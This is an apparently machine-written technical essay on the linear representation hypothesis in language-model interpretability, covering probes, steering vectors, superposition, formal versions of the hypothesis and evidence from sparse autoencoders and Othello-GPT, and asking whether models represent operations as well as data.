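# The linear representation hypothesis and whether it covers operations as well as data in language models

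## Activations, directions, and the difference between data and operations

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features, such as a concept or a quantity, as directions in the space of their internal activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position in the text it is processing. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, and has several versions of different strength. Most of the evidence for it concerns the contents of a text, such as whether it is in Arabic, whether a noun is plural, or which number appears in a sum. But language models also perform operations on these contents, such as translating, adding, and giving the opposite of a word. Whether the hypothesis extends to these operations is a separate question.

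### From tokens to word probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. For example, a capable model completes the prompt "hot is to cold as big is to" with "small". If each word is one token, the model starts with a sequence of eight vectors. Many designs also add a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

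Each of the eight vectors is the start of a residual stream: the running vector at one token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP layer. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the stream at token $i$ changes at layer $l$ as follows:

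$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ is the output of its MLP. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what it adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For each position it first computes how much to draw on every position up to and including that one. To do so it multiplies the vectors at the two positions by learned matrices, takes a dot product, and converts the resulting scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then multiplies each vector $x_j$ by a pair of further matrices and adds the weighted total to the stream:

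$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The position a head takes information from is therefore separate from how the head transforms that information. In the antonym prompt, "big" is two places before the end. The last position, where the model predicts the next word, holds no information about "big" until a head copies it there. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) note in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, that everything in attention is linear except the computation of the weights $A_{ij}$. With those weights fixed, a head only multiplies by a matrix and adds.

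An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feedforward layer, processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Loftus and colleagues treat the input vectors as pattern detectors. For example, a neuron might respond when the stream carries both "big" and some sign that an opposite is due, and its output vector might favour "small".

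The last step is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each of these with the final vector at the last position, and the result is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one. If "small" scores 5 and "large" scores 3, "small" comes out $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Since the final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, each logit is also a sum, and one can work out how much a given head contributed to "small". (Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, a step that analyses of this kind usually absorb into the neighbouring matrices.)

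Without layers, a transformer only embeds the current token and unembeds it again. Elhage and colleagues explain that the best such a model can do is approximate how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". At the end of the antonym prompt, its prediction would depend only on the word "to".

### Directions, and how researchers test them

Bau (2024) notes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that some individual neurons seem to encode a specific concept, but many others match nothing recognisable. This is a reason to describe a network's activations in terms of directions rather than individual neurons. A direction is a vector in activation space, ignoring its length, and a single neuron is the special case with a 1 in one entry and 0 in all the others. Word embeddings give the classic example of a more general direction. The vector for "king", minus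 "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" points roughly the same way as the step from "king" to "queen".

The case for directions is stronger still in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual entries have no special significance. Because all layers share the stream, researchers can identify a direction from the activations at one layer and analyse it at others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) uses this reasoning to justify doing so.

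A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, and an affine map also adds a constant vector. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation encodes temperature, with +1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold". Multiplying that coordinate by −1 turns each word into the other. Adding a fixed vector cannot do this, because adding −2 changes "hot" to "cold" but moves "cold" to −3.

Researchers often test whether activations encode a property by training a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the property from the activations. For example, they might collect activations from Arabic and English texts and fit a vector whose dot product with an activation separates the two languages. High accuracy shows that the property can be read linearly from the activations, but the model may not use that information.

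Two other methods intervene in the computation. Steering adds a vector to activations to change what the model does. For example, a researcher might subtract the average activation on English text from the average on French text, add the difference while the model processes an English prompt, and see whether it continues in French. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to test what they cause. A researcher could run the model on "hot is to cold as tall is to", but replace the activation at "tall" with the one "big" produced in the original prompt. If the answer changes from "short" to "small", that activation carried the identity of the word in a form that later layers use.

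In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices set by training. For example, a model given the list "tall: short, wet: dry, big:" will usually continue with "small". The antonym prompt is also a case of in-context learning, with "hot is to cold" as the only example.

### Data and operations

Data are what a computation works on, such as concepts, quantities, and the contents of variables. An operation is what the computation does to the data, a mapping from inputs to outputs such as antonym, successor, or country to capital. In the prompt "hot is to cold as big is to", the words are data and "antonym" is the operation. Either can change without the other. Replacing "big" with "tall" changes the data but not the operation. Replacing "cold" with "warm" changes the operation to "synonym", so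 the answer becomes "large". The model has to infer the operation from the pair "hot" and "cold", but the prompt could instead have stated it as an instruction, "give the opposite of big". A task is an operation that a prompt specifies through examples or an instruction.

The word "value" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a quantity or the content of a variable, as when $x$ has the value 5 (value as datum), or an evaluative trait such as honesty, which a model may show to a greater or lesser degree (value as disposition). A direction for the number 5 and a direction for honesty can both be called "value directions", but evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

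The distinction between data and operations is familiar from computer programs. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. Olah observes that understanding a program requires understanding both its variables and the operations that act on them. The statement `y = x + 5` means nothing to someone who does not know what $x$ and $y$ are, and $x$ and $y$ get their meaning from how the program uses them. In this analogy, data are in the activations and operations are in the weights, so a hypothesis about activations would not cover operations.

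The analogy does not settle the matter, however, because a program can also keep a record of an operation in memory. After someone presses 5 and then + on a pocket calculator, the machine has to store both the 5 and a code for the pending addition. The circuitry does the adding, but the code determines which circuitry is used. A calculator that could only add would not need this code. A language model can perform many operations with one set of weights, so it may have something similar in its activations.

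Evidence suggests that weights can perform an operation on their own. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports attention heads, in models of various sizes and architectures, whose matrices map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". The weights encode this operation whether or not the model is processing text. But the matrices don't show why the head attends to "big" when the prompt requires an opposite and not when it requires a synonym. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar case in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where a general-purpose addition module works on circular representations of numbers, so that the model can find the month six months after August. The points on the circle are the data, and the module is the operation, or at least the mechanism for it.

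The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a more general argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess-playing system probably has some internal representation of the board, but it may not need one of the rule for how knights move. It might look the rule up and apply it, or it might have a collection of circuits and heuristics that yield legal knight moves without the rule being stated anywhere. The essay calls the second case a tacit representation. Not every rule can be explicit, because the system would then need a further rule for applying each one, and so on without end. At some point the system has to act without consulting a rule, so some operations must lie in the weights alone. The argument does not show which ones, and it is compatible with explicit markers for many others.

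A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so its activations must differ when it performs different operations. Suppose a model given "big" answers "small" when the example pair is "hot" and "cold", and "large" when the pair is "hot" and "warm". The difference can only have come through the activations, but no activation has to represent "antonym". Attention heads could bring "hot", "cold" and "big" to the last position, and MLP neurons could respond to that particular combination by raising the score of "small". The activations would then contain only data, with no intermediate state that all antonym prompts have in common.

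Some experiments do suggest a common state. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, interventions on the company's Haiku model could swap the operation (antonym for synonym) separately from the word it applied to ("small" for "hot"). Other researchers have extracted function vectors, single vectors that trigger a task when added to the activations. These results are strong evidence that activations sometimes carry information about the operation. But a vector that switches a model from antonyms to synonyms might be a marker like the calculator's stored +, might perform part of the operation, or might only push the output toward a certain class of words. We would expect the swap to succeed in all three cases. The question is therefore whether language models represent operations, as well as data, as directions in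 their activations. Operations might instead take another form, such as a linear map, or have no representation apart from the weights that carry them out.

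## How the linear representation hypothesis is stated

### Features as directions, and superposition

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" was rare until Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. "Feature" has no agreed definition, but typical examples are that a text is in Arabic or that a review is positive. In this first version of the hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and an activation extends further along it when the feature is more strongly present.

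One reason to expect this is that a neuron computes a dot product, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. If the previous layer stored the feature nonlinearly, the network would need more steps to recover it.

Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, but a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only close to perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Interference is tolerable if features are sparse, so that only a few are active in any one text.

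*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is the sum of their two vectors, and its dot product with feature 1 is $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$ instead of 1. Its dot products with the three inactive features are −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, so a neuron that ignores negative inputs would correctly ignore all three. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, which are 144° apart, the dot product with each is only 0.19, while the dot product with feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them, is 0.62. The scheme works only if features 144° apart are rarely active together.

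Large models have far more dimensions, so their feature directions can overlap much less. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a dot product that averages zero, with a variance of $1/n$, which *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) puts at about 0.0013 for 768 dimensions. A typical overlap is then about 0.036, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. Superposition would also explain why many individual neurons match nothing recognisable. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several. *Toy Models of Superposition* drew its evidence from small networks trained on synthetic data, and described it as very unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

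### Some features, all features, and sums of features

The 2022 formulation does not specify how many features it covers. As Lee and colleagues recount, Lewis Smith distinguished in 2024 between a weak form, in which networks represent some of the features they use as linear directions, and a strong form, in which they represent all of them that way.

Researchers have found several counterexamples to the strong form, and one is enough to refute it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define features that do not split into independent one-dimensional parts. The usual example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which is still a linear subspace, so the hypothesis could be weakened to say that every feature occupies a subspace of some dimension. This weaker claim has little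 content unless the dimension is small, because any set of activations lies in some subspace, even if only the whole space.

By contrast, one good example is enough to establish the weak form, and no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that some features are represented linearly. An example also tells us little about other features, even ones with the same name. Lee and colleagues note that "gender" means the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another.

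There is also an additive form, which describes the whole activation:

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, a_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ a constant vector, $a_i$ the vector for feature $i$, and $z_i$ how strongly the text has that feature. The activation for a French sentence about a king might be the sum of a vector for French, one for royalty, one for male, and so on. This is a stronger claim than that each feature has a direction, because it also implies that the French vector is the same whether or not the text is about royalty, and that the activation contains nothing except features. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into sums with few nonzero terms, are based on this version.

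However, the equation alone is trivially true, because every activation is already a sum of neuron values, each multiplied by its neuron's axis, and a neuron's value depends on the text just as $z_i$ does. It becomes a hypothesis only with a further condition on the features, for example that they are sparse or that they mean something outside the model.

### Subspace, measurement and intervention

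Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, recalls that he wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, but quickly turned to asking what it means. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three claims in circulation:

- Subspace: all word pairs that differ only in one concept, such as gender, differ by parallel vectors.
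- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept off the activation.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They make these precise at the last step of the model, where the final activation $\lambda(x)$ for a context $x$ meets the unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ of each possible next word $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

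A concept $W$, such as male⇒female, is a factor that can vary on its own, and pairs of words that differ only in that factor define it. The subspace claim is that for every such pair, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector, $\bar\gamma_W$.

The measurement claim follows in one line. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities gives

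$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma_W$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that may differ from pair to pair. So $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a probe for gender. It even has an advantage over a trained probe. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a trained probe could use signs of French as evidence of maleness, but $\bar\gamma_W$ comes from word pairs and would not pick up that correlation.

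Intervention generally requires a vector other than $\bar\gamma_W$. If we add a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ to make the output more feminine, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by $\alpha v^\top \bar\gamma_W$, which should be positive. The log-odds of the French "roi" over "king" change in proportion to $v^\top \bar\gamma_Z$, where $Z$ is English⇒French, and this should be zero. The same must hold for every concept that is causally separable from gender, meaning that the two can vary independently. Gender and English⇒French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because an English word cannot be changed into French and Russian at once. If $\bar\gamma_W$ has a nonzero inner product with $\bar\gamma_Z$, adding it changes the language as well as the gender.

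Park and colleagues join the two vectors by changing the geometry. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. The dot product $u^\top v$ is the familiar one, but $u^\top M v$ also qualifies for any symmetric positive definite matrix $M$. Training does not single out the dot product. If we multiply every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose, all the model's probabilities stay the same, but the angles between word vectors change. They therefore choose an inner product on other grounds. A causal inner product is one in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular:

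$$\bar\gamma_W^\top M\, \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a zero dot product with every separable $\bar\gamma_Z$. These are the conditions for steering, so $M$ converts the measuring vector into the steering vector, provided that there are enough separable concepts to span the space. In the new geometry, a single direction serves for both measuring and steering.

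It remains to find $M$. Listing all concepts is impractical, so Park and colleagues assume that the value of a randomly chosen word on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man. This narrows the options, and they choose

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The choice is partly a convention. The assumption leaves one free parameter per dimension, and they say they have no principle for setting them.

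Using pairs also restricts the theory to concepts with a natural contrast. "About an animal," for example, has no opposite in the way that "male" does. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formalization to features without a natural contrast.

### Random concepts and the last layer

Both papers report that the predicted right angles appear in real models. Golechha and colleagues reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the same angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. Whitening, the step that applies the causal inner product, multiplies the word vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which spreads them evenly in all directions. After whitening,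 Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding vectors.

This is a good objection to treating near-perpendicularity as evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. It does not affect the theorem, which concerns what follows if a causal inner product exists. It also does not undermine the subspace claim, because random difference vectors would be nearly perpendicular to one another, not aligned along a shared direction. The alignment of king–queen with man–woman is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the near-perpendicularity of gender and language.

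The theory also covers only the last layer, because its derivation uses the softmax, which acts only on the final activation. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the theorem does not cover. They do show that the claims are linked in one respect at any layer, since adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$. But this is true of any vector, and it does not establish whether later layers respond to the change.

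### Why training might produce linear structure

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of linear representations based on a simplified picture of text. Each next word corresponds to one setting of a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". The model learns one vector for each context and one for each word, and the softmax of their dot products has to match the correct next-word probabilities.

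Suppose the odds of female to male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The log-odds are the dot product of the context vector with a difference between two word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" or "woman" minus "man". Each of these differences must then have the same dot product with every such context vector, so the differences are equal, at least within the space that these context vectors span. This is a strong assumption, because in real text the odds vary with the context.

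The main argument concerns contexts that do settle gender. After such a context, a word of the wrong gender should have a probability close to zero, and a softmax can approach zero only if the dot products keep growing. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, therefore keeps pushing the two words apart. Many directions would separate them, but earlier work on classification showed that gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin between the two classes. Since king–queen and man–woman pose the same classification problem, their differences come to point the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed context vectors. If the context vectors are trained as well, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between contexts also aligns with the difference between words. The measuring and steering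 directions then coincide under the ordinary dot product, which may be why researchers can often use it without trouble.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the word differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages aligned better with related word-level concepts than with unrelated ones. This alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

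The theorem covers only part of the training problem, and real words do not correspond one-to-one to settings of concepts. Like the causal inner product, the argument concerns the final activation. It gives a plausible reason for linear structure where the model predicts the next word, but a weaker one for structure in the middle layers. It also does not explain why some features are linear and others are not, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

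### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues argue that asking whether the hypothesis is true requires specifying a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. The dataset alone can change the answer. The GloVe word embeddings reportedly scored 75% on one set of analogy tests and under 30% on a larger one.

They then separate two claims. Representation formation means that the feature is linearly readable at that location. Formally, there must be a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

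$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W h(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $y_f(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $\ell_f$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept on average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. For example, the claim might be that a probe on layer 15 of a certain model can tell singular from plural subjects in at least 95% of sentences from a certain source. Unlike the weak form, this can turn out to be false.

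Representation use means that the model relies on the feature when it produces its output. To show this, researchers have to state an intervention in advance and find that it causes the corresponding change, because a probe alone cannot establish use, however accurate it is. For example, if we move the activation from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

Stating the hypothesis this precisely makes it less general. A confirmed result about plural subjects at layer 15 is not evidence about sentiment, or about layer 20. Many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors, but Lee and colleagues object that results for some features and layers cannot justify using these tools on others.

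### Steering vectors and probes are different objects

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask when two sets of activations count as the same representation. Suppose we make one coordinate of a network's activations ten times larger and the weights that multiply it ten times smaller. The network still computes the same function, but a steering vector that moved the coordinate by 2 must now move it by 20 to have the same effect, and a probe that gave the coordinate a weight of 1 now needs a weight of 0.1 to produce the same output.

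In general, if every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$ for an invertible matrix $A$, a displacement $v$ (the kind of vector used in steering) and a probe $w$ change in different ways:

$$v \mapsto A v, \qquad w \mapsto A^{-\top} w$$

Probe weights and steering vectors are both stored as lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often add probe weights to activations as if they were steering vectors, or compare the two by cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent under every change of basis, except the rule that sends every probe to zero. The conversion therefore requires an inner product, which $M$ supplies in the theory of Park and colleagues.

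The "group" in the title is the set of changes that we regard as mere redescription. If it contains only rotations, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, and the distinction between probes and displacements disappears. But some parts of a transformer permit more than rotations. For example, an attention head scores two positions by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every score unchanged (position encodings restrict this somewhat), so the angle between two keys is not a fact about what the head computes.

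Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces a single set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have. But they argue that a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in what kind of object they take a feature to be and in which changes to the activations should leave that object the same.

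### Storing features and reading them

The additive form describes how a network stores features. It does not guarantee that a later layer can read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate linear representation, in which the activation is a sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$, from linear access, in which each feature $i$ also has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its value to within a small error. Applying the probe to the sum gives

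$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = \sum_{j} z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

This is close to $z_i$ only if the probe for feature $i$ has a dot product near 1 with that feature's vector and near 0 with every other feature's vector.

This condition does not require the feature vectors to be perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" separate them perfectly. In higher dimensions, a feature's probe can be almost perpendicular to its own vector, and the vectors of different features can point in almost the same direction. Neither can happen if every feature vector and every probe has a length close to 1. So finding that features are not perpendicular would not refute the hypothesis, and finding that they are would give it little support.

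How many dimensions $d$ does a layer need to hold $m$ features, if at most $k$ are active at once? If the later computation can use any method to recover them, a classical result in signal processing gives

$$d = O\!\left(k \log \tfrac{m}{k}\right)$$

as sufficient. The notation means "at most a constant multiple of". For linear access, Garg and colleagues prove that

$$d = O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2 \log m\right) \text{ is enough, and } d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\tfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log \tfrac{m}{k}\right) \text{ is necessary}$$

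where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of", and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, on which the constants depend.

The upper bound comes from giving the features random directions and using the same vectors as probes. If every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, the interference from $k$ active features stays below $\varepsilon$. Since overlaps between random directions in $d$ dimensions shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$, making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions. The lower bound shows that no other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. It holds because the matrix of dot products between probes and feature vectors has rank at most $d$, and a low-rank matrix cannot be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 everywhere else.

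The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so going from a million features to a trillion roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed, $d$. This supports superposition, because a layer can in principle hold exponentially more readable features than it has neurons. $d$ grows much faster with the number of features active at once. Doubling that number roughly doubles $d$ if any method of reading is allowed, but roughly quadruples $d$ if the reading must be linear. Adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function to the probe, as a neuron does, does little to reduce the dimensions needed. The bounds apply to the best possible arrangement of vectors, which training may not find.

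### Features of the input

Most of these versions define a feature in terms of the text. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes features of the input. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which can exist independently of any language model. Lee and colleagues also treat the true value $y_f(x)$ as a function of the input. Under these definitions, "this prompt asks for an opposite" could be a feature, because it is a fact about the prompt. But the operation that turns "big" into "small" is not a property of any text, and the definitions don't cover how a network represents it.

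Park and colleagues start from pairs of output words, and some of their concepts look like operations. For example, English⇒French relates "king" to "roi" much as translation does. But the subspace claim describes only how the vectors for the two words are arranged at the output, not how a model asked for the French word for "king" arrives at "roi". The weak and strong forms of the hypothesis refer only to the features a network uses, and do not specify whether an operation could be a feature.

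## Evidence that concepts and values are represented linearly

### Word analogies

The oldest evidence for linear representation is the king–queen analogy, which Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, a network that reads text one word at a time. Researchers turned such analogies into a test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they compute

$$\mathrm{emb}(b) - \mathrm{emb}(a) + \mathrm{emb}(c)$$

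where emb stands for a word's vector, and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If all pairs in a relation differed by the same vector, this method would rarely miss. The drop in GloVe's score from 75% to under 30% that Lee and colleagues report came on BATS, a larger benchmark of grammatical and semantic relations from 2016. Some relations in GloVe do have a shared difference vector, but most of a broad sample apparently do not.

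Later work on language models had similarly mixed results. In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found shared directions for gender, plurality, translation and country to capital, but not for part to whole. Their theory and these results apply only to the last layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Word pairs only help with concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders are a way to find features without choosing them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce the activations of a larger one. A matrix $E$ turns each activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, a function called ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix $D$ rebuilds the activation from those that remain. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, training looks for the matrices that minimise

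$$\sum_x \Big[\, \lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0 \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. A count has no useful gradient, so in practice researchers replace it with a smoother penalty. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts in which its number is large.

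One early study found a direction for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M, a very small model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, security vulnerabilities, deception, and code that implements addition. When they increased the activation of the bridge feature, the model wrote about the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to the feature, whereas the texts that activate it show only that the model forms it.

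This is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, but poor evidence for the additive form, that activations consist only of such features, because a sparse autoencoder returns directions whatever the activations look like. In an example from Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a language model places words along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other. The autoencoder covers this curve with more than twenty features. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with or containing the prefix 'Port'" and a description of triangle geometry, and none of them mentions rhyme.

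### Concept directions in a frontier model

Most studies of linear representation use small or old models. An exception is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 and which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. It derives one direction per vocabulary token from the model's own computation. Suppose we slightly change the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final activation at that position and at those after it. Averaging this effect over positions and a thousand prompts gives a matrix

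$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by $J_\ell$ gives each token a direction at layer $\ell$. Moving an activation along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

In the main experiment, researchers ask the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was about to name soccer, they swap the activation's components along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and leave everything perpendicular to the two unchanged. The model then names rugby. Across fourteen categories, the substitute reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials, although it had never been in the top ten before the swap.

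This is causal evidence, but the method partly guarantees the result, since it derives the directions from effects on output words. Another experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers added the "lightning" direction while the model read a user's message. The model did not write "lightning" immediately, but reported it later, when it had to say what thought someone had planted in its activations. So the direction seems to carry the concept in a form that the model can keep and use later.

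The researchers also built concept vectors by a more common method, taking the average activation before a reply to "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They split each vector into a part made of sixteen token directions and a remainder. The token part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping concepts along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. The 5% fell to zero when they kept the token directions at their original values. Most of a concept vector therefore has almost no influence on what the model reports, although it may play a role in other computations.

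These results add evidence from a frontier model that language models causally use concept directions. They do not test the whole hypothesis, because the analysis assumes that activations are sparse sums of linear features, and its directions cover only concepts that a single token can name.

### The Othello board

A data value is a harder case than a concept because the model may have to update it. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Knowing what is on each square helps with this prediction, and the state of a square is much like a variable that a program updates as the game goes on.

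Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. According to Lee and colleagues, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer.

The two labels carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so why does one work and the other fail? Write $s = +1$ for a black piece and $-1$ for a white one, and $p = +1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. A piece is "mine" if $m = sp$ equals $+1$, so

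$$s = m\,p$$

If the network stores $m$ along one direction, a probe for colour would need a positive weight on that direction on black's turns and a negative weight on white's, but a linear probe's weights are fixed. Storing $p$ along a second direction would not help, because colour is the product of $m$ and $p$, and a product of two numbers is not a weighted sum of them.

A failed probe is therefore evidence only about the label it was trained on, which is easy to forget. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) still gives the state of a game board as an example of a highly nonlinear representation. But if every failure can be blamed on a bad label, no probe could refute the hypothesis. In this case the new label is a natural one, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players and a network that represents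 pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn those rules only once. A probe's accuracy also shows only that the network forms the feature, not that the network uses it.

### Places, dates and curves that probes can read

Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia models could predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. The predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. As with the Othello board, being able to decode these values doesn't show that the model uses them.

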